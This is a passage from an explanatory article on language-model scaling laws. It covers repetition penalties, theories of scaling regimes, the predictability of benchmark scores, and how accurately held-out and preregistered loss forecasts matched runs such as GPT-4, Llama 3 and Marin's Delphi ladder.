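The last column adds a squared term, so the break is compared with a gently curved line instead of a straight one. Even ten runs past the break, covering a thousandfold increase in compute, are then too few to detect a change of 0.005, because the curve can fit most of it. An analyst may be confident that the slope has changed without knowing whether it changed at one point or gradually. The two can give different forecasts, because a gradual change may continue beyond the data, while a completed break leaves a new constant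 slope.

Runs well below a sharp break may be useless for forecasting above it, and Caballero and colleagues sometimes recommend dropping them. This is reasonable once the break is well established. But if an analyst drops runs because they do not fit a straight line, choosing the cutoff is another search that the usual standard errors do not account for.

### When fresh text runs out

Repeating training text changes the slope of a loss curve. The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new, but a run that has used all the available text has to repeat it. Each further pass (or epoch) lowers the loss by less, and eventually repetition makes the loss rise. A laboratory can anticipate this change of slope because it knows how much text it has.

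Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left[U(1+R)\right]^{\beta}} + P R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The third term counts repeated tokens as new, and the last term adds a penalty for overfitting. They fitted the Chinchilla part to 60 one-epoch runs, then held it fixed while fitting the penalty. The fitted $\delta$ was 1.675, so the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. It also grows with model size.

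With their constants, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens has these losses:

| Epochs | Loss if all tokens were new | Penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.005 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 0.033 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.135 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 0.288 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 0.484 | 3.41 |

The loss is lowest at about eight epochs. At two epochs, the penalty is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (0.008 nats), so an analyst whose runs stopped there would see no sign of the later rise.

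An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) lets the value of repeated tokens shrink towards zero but cannot predict a rise in loss. On the repeated-data runs of Lovelace and colleagues, its $R^2$ was 0.58, compared with 0.99 for the new law. The new law has more free parameters for repetition, but a version with only one such parameter still reached 0.95.

They also trained the model that each law predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. These were a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs (the Chinchilla law), a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven (the 2023 law), and a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three (the new law). The new law's model had the lowest loss, 0.09 nats below the 2023 law's model. This result is better evidence for the new law than the $R^2$, because the model was about twice the size of the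 largest model in the fit.

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced their disagreement with this recommendation to the earlier study's Chinchilla constants, which came from another group's runs. These constants explained only 71 percent of the variance in the earlier study's own single-epoch runs, where no data is repeated. The terms meant to describe repetition had partly compensated for this misfit. Refitting the constants reversed the recommendation.

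The turning point also depends on the training recipe. A tenfold increase in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the coefficient of the one-parameter penalty by about 70 percent but also raised the loss of single-epoch runs. The study covers at most 16 epochs, and its law does not describe double descent, so it does not establish that the loss keeps rising at much larger scales.

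### Theories of scaling regimes

If a theory could predict where the slope changes, a laboratory would not need runs past the break. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derived two kinds of scaling with different exponents.

In variance-limited scaling, the model size is fixed and the amount of data $D$ grows. The trained model approaches the one that unlimited data would produce, and the variance from using a finite sample shrinks as $1/D$. If the loss is a smooth function of the model's outputs, its excess over the limiting loss also shrinks as $1/D$, which is an exponent of 1. A similar argument applies to the width of a network when the data are fixed.

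In resolution-limited scaling, the model is effectively unlimited and only the data hold it back. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions. The distance from a test point to the nearest training example then shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, because halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. If the loss grows as the $n$th power of this distance, then

$$L \propto D^{-n/d}.$$

Bahri and colleagues expect $n$ to be at least 4 for a model that is accurately piecewise linear. With $n = 4$ and $d = 20$, the exponent is 0.2. The exponents followed $4/d$ in experiments on artificial data with a known number of dimensions, but the relation was less clear for standard image datasets.

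The loss curve for a model of fixed size could therefore change slope as the amount of training data grows. At first, the amount of data limits performance and the exponent is small. Later, the model's size limits performance, and the loss approaches that model's floor with an exponent of 1. But the theory's conditions are limiting cases, such as having many more parameters than examples, and it doesn't specify the number of tokens at which a particular language model passes from one kind of scaling to the other.

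*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) objects to calling these separate regimes. In the linear models it solves, one quantity is the bottleneck at any point and has the small exponent, while the other has an exponent of 1. On this view, the slope changes when the bottleneck changes. A series of training runs that increases parameters and tokens together might never reach that change.

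Other theories divide tasks into phases. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) solves a simple model trained on unlimited data and finds four main phases, each with its own formulas for the compute-optimal exponents. The boundaries depend on the complexity of the data and of the target function. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) also derives different exponents for hard, easy and very easy tasks. A task stays in one phase however much compute it gets, so the phases explain why exponents differ between tasks but don't predict where a single curve will break. Changing the training data could move a ladder from one phase to another.

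*Neural Scaling Universality* proposes instead that general features of language models fix the exponents, and that changes in data or architecture alter only the coefficients. It attributes an exponent of 1/3 in training to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If the exponents are fixed in this way, a change in the slope of the total loss would more likely come from the floor, or from one term overtaking another, than from a new exponent. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs full verification.

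These theories help explain why slopes might change, but none predicts where the next break in a language model's loss will occur. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes that it is unclear how such theoretical models carry over to language models.

### Benchmark scores

Breaks and plateaus are more common in benchmark scores than in the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to the loss on a validation text. They counted a task as predictable if its score $y$ improved smoothly with the loss $x$ along a curve

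$$y = a e^{cx} + b.$$

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) did so. The other 28 fell into five groups. On inverse tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved. On nonmonotonic tasks, scores changed direction. On noisy tasks, scores improved but with a lot of scatter, and on trendless tasks they had no clear relation to the loss. On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply along an S-shaped curve.

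These labels describe a task under one set of experimental choices. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one study and followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study, where the models covered a wider range of losses, but not in the second, where the range was too narrow to reveal it. The 39 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks are inherently predictable. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the irregular cases may reflect small samples or poor measurement.

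Which models appear to improve sooner can also depend on the validation text. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on one text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

Harsh scoring may create some of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If each token is right independently with probability $p$, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues made this kind of argument in 2023, and measuring $p$ directly would remove the apparent breakthrough. But Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. A user who needs the whole answer to be right also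 has to forecast $p^{10}$, even if $p$ itself rises smoothly.

Another approach is to predict the score in two stages, from compute to loss and from loss to score. The first stage is usually smooth, but the second can fail even when the loss forecast is perfect. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gave an S-shaped law the true average loss at each later point in a training run, and the law's predicted accuracy was still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. A neural network given the loss on individual tokens and the scores from the first fifth of the run, but no future losses, was off by 1.99 points. Two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens, so the average discards useful information. On eight of ten benchmarks, a version of the network given only past scores even beat one that was also given average token probabilities.

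Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and, for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, fitted

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. This two-parameter law produces an S-shaped curve without any break. For example, take a test with four choices per question, an invented $\alpha$ of 0.3, and an accuracy of 40 percent at some amount of compute. With 100 times less compute, the law gives 25.1 percent, almost exactly chance. With 100 times more it gives 75 percent, and with 10,000 times more, 93 percent. What looks like a plateau followed by a breakthrough can thus be a single power law in $-\log Q$.

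The direct law was fitted to runs of up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs and used to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken law with one break. Each law had the lower error on six benchmarks, so the simpler direct law's advantage is slight. The two-stage methods did clearly worse in a separate comparison, with average relative errors of 6.4 and 6.7 percent against 2.0 percent for the direct law. In that comparison, the broken law fitted the runs used for fitting more closely than the direct law did, but its relative error on the larger runs was higher, at 2.7 percent.

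These results only weakly contradict the 39 percent figure. Krajewski and colleagues used one recipe, one mixture of data and 12 popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks included many that were less regular. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The law therefore describes performance on a task after it has left the plateau. It has not been shown to predict when performance still at chance will start to improve, and the addition experiment had the same difficulty.

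Training data can keep a task on the plateau regardless of compute. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone, accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance on eight tasks but stayed at chance on tasks involving code and mathematics. Instruction tuning and similar methods can also shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, so a law fitted to pretrained models may not hold after this later training.

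## Tests against larger models that were held out

A held-out test compares a scaling law's forecast with the result of a larger run that was left out of the fit. This is the most direct evidence about extrapolation, because every source of error affects the result: a wrong formula, parameters that the ladder could not determine, badly tuned small runs, or a break between the ladder and the target. The test also doesn't require assuming a true law, as a simulation does, or assuming that the formula is right, as a bootstrap interval does.

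Testing a forecast against a held-out larger model doesn't show why the forecast missed, and an accurate forecast may be luck. In the IsoFLOP simulations, one error was only 0.2 percent because two larger errors happened to cancel. If a method's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percent, about one forecast in six will land within 0.2 percent of the outcome.

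### Distance, timing and units

How good a given error is depends on the extrapolation factor, and a forecast of no improvement is a useful baseline. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, if the largest run in a ladder has a loss of 2.53, doubling the compute lowers the loss to 2.45, so a forecast of no improvement would be wrong by only 3.4 percent. At 300 times the compute, it would be wrong by 22 percent. An error of 1 percent is therefore unimpressive at twice the compute but very good at 300 times. It also matters whether the factor refers to parameters or compute, since eight times the parameters means 64 times the compute if tokens grow in proportion.

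A forecast is more convincing if the analyst fixed it before seeing the outcome, because afterwards the analyst can choose among many formulas, cutoffs and Huber thresholds. If ten formulas had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the chance that at least one would land within 0.25 percent of the outcome would be 89 percent. Formulas fitted to the same ladder share much of their error, so the real chance is lower, but reporting only the best formula still makes extrapolation look easier than it is.

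Most tests report the error as a percentage of the total loss, which hides how much compute it represents. If the forecast is wrong by a fraction $e$ of the loss $L$, it is wrong by $eL/(L-E)$ of the reducible loss. With a compute exponent $\gamma$ for the reducible loss, the corresponding error in compute is a factor of about

$$\left(1+\frac{eL}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

At a loss of 2.0 with $E = 1.8$, a 1 percent error is 0.02 nats, or 10 percent of the reducible loss. With $\gamma = 0.18$, that corresponds to a factor of $1.1^{1/0.18} \approx 1.7$ in compute. The table gives the same conversion at other losses.

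| Loss | 1 percent of the loss | Share of reducible loss | Factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.034 | 2.1% | 1.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 3.6% | 1.22 |
| 2.1 | 0.021 | 7.0% | 1.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.020 | 10% | 1.70 |
| 1.9 | 0.019 | 19% | 2.63 |

A constant percentage error therefore becomes more serious as models improve. The conversion is uncertain because it depends on $E$. At a loss of 2.0, the factor is 1.4 if $E$ is 1.7 and 2.8 if $E$ is 1.9.

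### Early tests

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, fitted a formula for error as a function of model size and amount of data. On nine image and text datasets, he fitted it to only the smaller combinations of the two and predicted the error for the larger ones. The extrapolations failed when the fitted points lay near the initial plateau, where a network does little better than guessing. Such points contain almost no information about how fast the error will fall later.

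Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed choosing between formulas by their extrapolation error instead of their fit. In one example, they trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted a power law plus a constant to its error rate. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave nearly identical curves on those data. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 best predicted the error rate between 1 and 2 billion examples.

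They also proposed a formula that allows for the initial plateau:

$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}} = \beta x^{c}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error at scale $x$, $\varepsilon_0$ is the error from random guessing, $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the limit at large scale, and $c$ is negative. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an ordinary power law plus a constant. The formula was tested on an artificial problem with 20 percent of its labels flipped, so the lowest possible error was known to be 0.2. The power law plus a constant recovered the right behaviour only when every fitted point came after both the initial plateau and the steep transition that follows it. The new formula also worked when the fit included those earlier stages.

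The paper came with a benchmark of 90 tasks for comparing formulas. For five language models, the typical extrapolation error was 1.5 to 2.3 percent for a pure power law and 0.06 to 0.19 percent once the formula included a constant. Errors were larger for five translation models, at 17 to 26 percent for the pure power law, 1.3 to 5.6 percent for the power law plus a constant, and 1.0 to 3.0 percent for the new formula.

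The held-out points had at most twice the scale of the fitted ones, so these were short extrapolations. The ranking of formulas also depended on which ones were compared. Against three older formulas, the new formula extrapolated best on more than 70 percent of the image tasks, but it fell far behind when Caballero and colleagues added their broken power law.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal codebase. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate but shows the agreement only in a graph, with no numerical error. It also does not disclose GPT-4's compute, so outsiders cannot repeat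 the fit or express the forecast error as a difference in compute.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left out the hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

For Llama 3, Meta (2024) forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It first predicted the probability that the model would assign to the right answers, then converted this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The scaling runs used up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the largest model used $3.8\times10^{25}$, 3,800 times as much. The forecast was slightly too low. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the S-shaped curve, so the forecast was not purely an extrapolation from the scaling runs.

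### Large collections of runs

A single forecast may succeed by luck, so some researchers have tested many at once. Videau and colleagues held out 112 high-compute Farseer runs, on which their coupled law had an average error of 0.60 percent, 3.9 times lower than the Chinchilla law's. Farseer's creators had proposed a law with many more parameters and reported that it extrapolated much better than the Chinchilla law. The coupled law beat this law too, so the extra parameters were apparently not needed.

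The Chinchilla law had its largest errors near the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, where most forecasts are made. The coupled law's error stayed below 0.9 percent whether models had too little data, about the right amount or too much. *Practical Scaling Laws* also separates two kinds of test, one that holds out the runs with the most compute and one that holds out the runs with the most data. A law that divides the loss wrongly between model size and data can pass the first and fail the second.

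*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with more flexible methods on two large collections of runs with varied training settings. One method, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Another, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables to predict missing entries in a new table; here it predicted corrections to a fitted Chinchilla law. The table gives the average error in predicted final loss, first for new runs at model sizes already in the data and then for larger models.

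| Method | Marin, same sizes | Marin, larger | StepLaw, same sizes | StepLaw, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric law | 0.0285 | 0.0205 | 0.0234 | 0.0257 |
| XGBoost | 0.0147 | 0.0356 | 0.0103 | 0.0226 |
| TabPFN | 0.0080 | 0.0178 | 0.0063 | 0.0227 |

At model sizes covered by the fitting data, TabPFN's error was less than a third of the parametric law's, but on larger models its advantage shrank to 12 or 13 percent. XGBoost also beat the law easily at the covered sizes, but it did much worse than the law on the larger Marin models. Testing on runs held out at random from within a ladder would therefore have greatly overstated how well these flexible methods extrapolate.

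*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen and colleagues, covers more model families, fitting over 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. As summarised in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, it recommends training about five models of different sizes, using intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses, and leaving out losses from before the first 10 billion tokens because they are noisy and make the predictions worse. Larger models generally improve the predictions, but a laboratory can save compute by training the target model on about 30 percent of its data and extrapolating. A laboratory that can train only one small model can borrow the law's other parameters from another model family, but this assumes that the two families scale alike.

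Scaling laws can also be tested on whether they predict which of two options will be better, and they did poorly on this in *DataDecide* (2025). Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tried to predict which recipes would score higher on benchmarks at the largest size. Ranking the recipes at one small size, such as 150 million parameters, gave the right answer for about 80 percent of pairs. None of eight scaling-law variants did better for the same compute.

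One likely reason is that extrapolation amplifies noise. For the five-run ladder in the earlier example, the squared leverages sum to 1.8. The forecast difference between two recipes at 100 times the compute would then have $\sqrt{1.8} = 1.34$ times as much noise as the difference between two single runs, even if $E$ were known. Ranking at one size avoids this extra noise, though it fails when the recipes' curves cross. So a law that forecasts loss reasonably well can still be a poor way to choose between recipes that differ only slightly.

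A good loss forecast does not guarantee the right model size. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for scaling analysis, the Chinchilla formula consistently extrapolated loss better than a simple power law did, but it had no such advantage in predicting the optimal model size. The accuracy of those size predictions depended mainly on whether the small runs traced the compute-optimal path clearly enough.

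### Forecasts made before the run

Several teams have recently published forecasts with measured errors. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, the largest using $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. The team then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most. If the method's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1 percent, all five would be within 0.66 percent only about 3 percent of the time. The five forecasts share some of their error because they come from one fit, but they are still better evidence than a single accurate forecast.

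The longest such test for a language model comes from Delphi, the scaling ladder that Will Held and colleagues built for Marin, which develops its models in public. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model in the ladder, describes the forecast for a target with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion training tokens and a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOPs. The team based the forecast on runs with 300 times less compute and registered it in advance. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. At a loss of 2.0 with $E = 1.8$, an error of that size would correspond to about 12 percent in compute.

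The forecast depended on the recipe as well as the formula. Delphi's recipe sets the model's dimensions and training settings for any budget, including a lower learning rate for longer runs, so the large model followed the same rules as the small ones. A laboratory that changed its recipe between the small models and the large one could not expect the same accuracy.

Li and Liu report an error of 0.018 nats for the team's forecasts on Delphi's held-out runs. This is well above 0.2 percent, which would be 0.004 nats at a loss of 2.0. The largest run may have been one of the better-predicted ones, or the two figures may refer to different measurements. A plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much, so the success supports the team's procedure rather than Chinchilla fits in general. Mlodozeniec and Frei found a wide range of near-optimal Chinchilla fits for the published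 ladders. The success is compatible with that finding, since a good forecast does not mean that the data ruled out bad ones.

Marin then forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and again used $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252. The final loss was lower, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the difference at under 1 percent. This is still a forecasting error, even though the model did better than predicted. If $E$ were 1.8 for this text, a 1 percent error in the loss would correspond to a factor of about 1.3 in compute.

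The following table brings together the tests for which the extrapolation factor is known.

| Test | Time of forecast | Extrapolation factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation models (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | After the runs | 2 | 1.3–5.6% |
| Language models (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | After the runs | 2 | 0.06–0.19% |
| Particle physics (*Predict before you train*) | Before the runs | Up to 113 | 0.26% on average |
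| Delphi (Marin) | Before the run | 300 | Within 0.2% |
| Llama 3, benchmark accuracy (Meta) | Not stated | 3,800 | Slightly too low |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Early in the run | 10,000 | No figure given |

The errors do not grow with the extrapolation factor across these tests, but the tests use different data and formulas, and the teams that extrapolated furthest probably controlled their training most carefully. Within one ladder, distance clearly matters. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that uncertainty in the exponent affects the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by 0.7 percent at twice the compute and by 5.9 percent at 300 times.

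*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers see the effect on real runs. It covers midtraining, a further stage of training after the main one, and has a slider that removes the largest runs from the fit. The predictions for held-out runs at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOPs get worse as the fitted range shrinks, and eventually the fit collapses.

A successful test is also weak evidence about scales far beyond it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies a method that enlarges a model during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with 8 times the compute of the largest fitted run matched the predicted curves for benchmark performance. The fitted laws imply that the method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at that scale and 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. But the 2.7 figure is for a budget about 8,000 times that of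 the test run, and it assumes that the enlarged and ordinary models have the same irreducible loss. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording research on model architectures, also reports runs that follow the fitted curve at up to about ten times the largest fitted budget. Those runs stayed within the fitted runs' range of tokens per parameter, so they did not test the law at other ratios.

### A forecast followed during training

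Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a collection of texts used to measure loss. In early September, Hall described the run as "lining up with our predictions".

On 25 August, Li and Liu froze a TabPFN forecast for a large training run, based on four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84 percent of the large run. They compared the forecast with the next 14 checkpoints, which reached 14.61 percent of training. The average error was 0.0216 nats, against 0.0576 for Marin's official scaling law. But the official law had not used the early measurements, and without them TabPFN's error was 0.0788, worse than the official law's.

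Early measurements from the target run can therefore greatly improve a forecast. Such a forecast can help a laboratory notice that a run is going wrong, but it comes too late to help decide whether to start it. The comparison also covers only the first seventh of training and does not show which method better predicted the final loss.

TabPFN's 90 percent interval contained all 14 later measurements. Even if the measurements were independent, a perfectly calibrated interval would contain all 14 of them 23 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the interval is well calibrated or too wide. Measurements from one run are in fact strongly correlated. Li and Liu froze their predictions in advance but settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived.

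The run finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records several changes during the run, including an update to the data mixture, a second data phase and two increases in context length. Some of these changes may have been planned from the start. Any that were not would make the final score harder to interpret, because a change in the data can move the loss towards the forecast or away from it.

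### Unpublished failures and adjusted recipes

Published forecasts are probably more accurate than forecasts in general. A company has little reason to announce that an expensive model missed its predicted loss, and a run that someone abandons halfway has no final loss to compare. Suppose errors are normally distributed and teams publish only those smaller than one standard deviation. About a third of the results would go unpublished, and the standard deviation of the published errors would be

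$$\sqrt{1-\frac{2\varphi(1)}{2\Phi(1)-1}} \approx 0.54$$

times the true one, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. Readers would think the forecasts nearly twice as accurate as they were, even though every published number was correct.

A team that registers a forecast cannot change it later, but can still change the training run. If the loss rises above the predicted curve, engineers may look for a bug, lower the learning rate or restart from an earlier checkpoint. They are less likely to intervene when the loss is below the curve. Using a scaling law this way is sensible and may uncover real faults, but the run is no longer an independent test because the forecast has influenced the outcome.

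*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that scaling succeeds only when many components work well at once. If so, a smooth published curve shows what happens when they all work. A laboratory planning a large run also needs to know how often they fail, which cannot be estimated from successful runs alone.

Large models can also fail in ways that small models don't. In Marin's public record of a 32-billion-parameter run, the loss behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps but had many more sudden spikes than the project had seen at 8 billion parameters. Outside observers disagreed about whether the run was bound to fail. With public records like this one, readers can count the interventions and failed attempts as well as the forecasts that proved accurate. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, outsiders have only the companies' own accounts of how the forecasts turned out.
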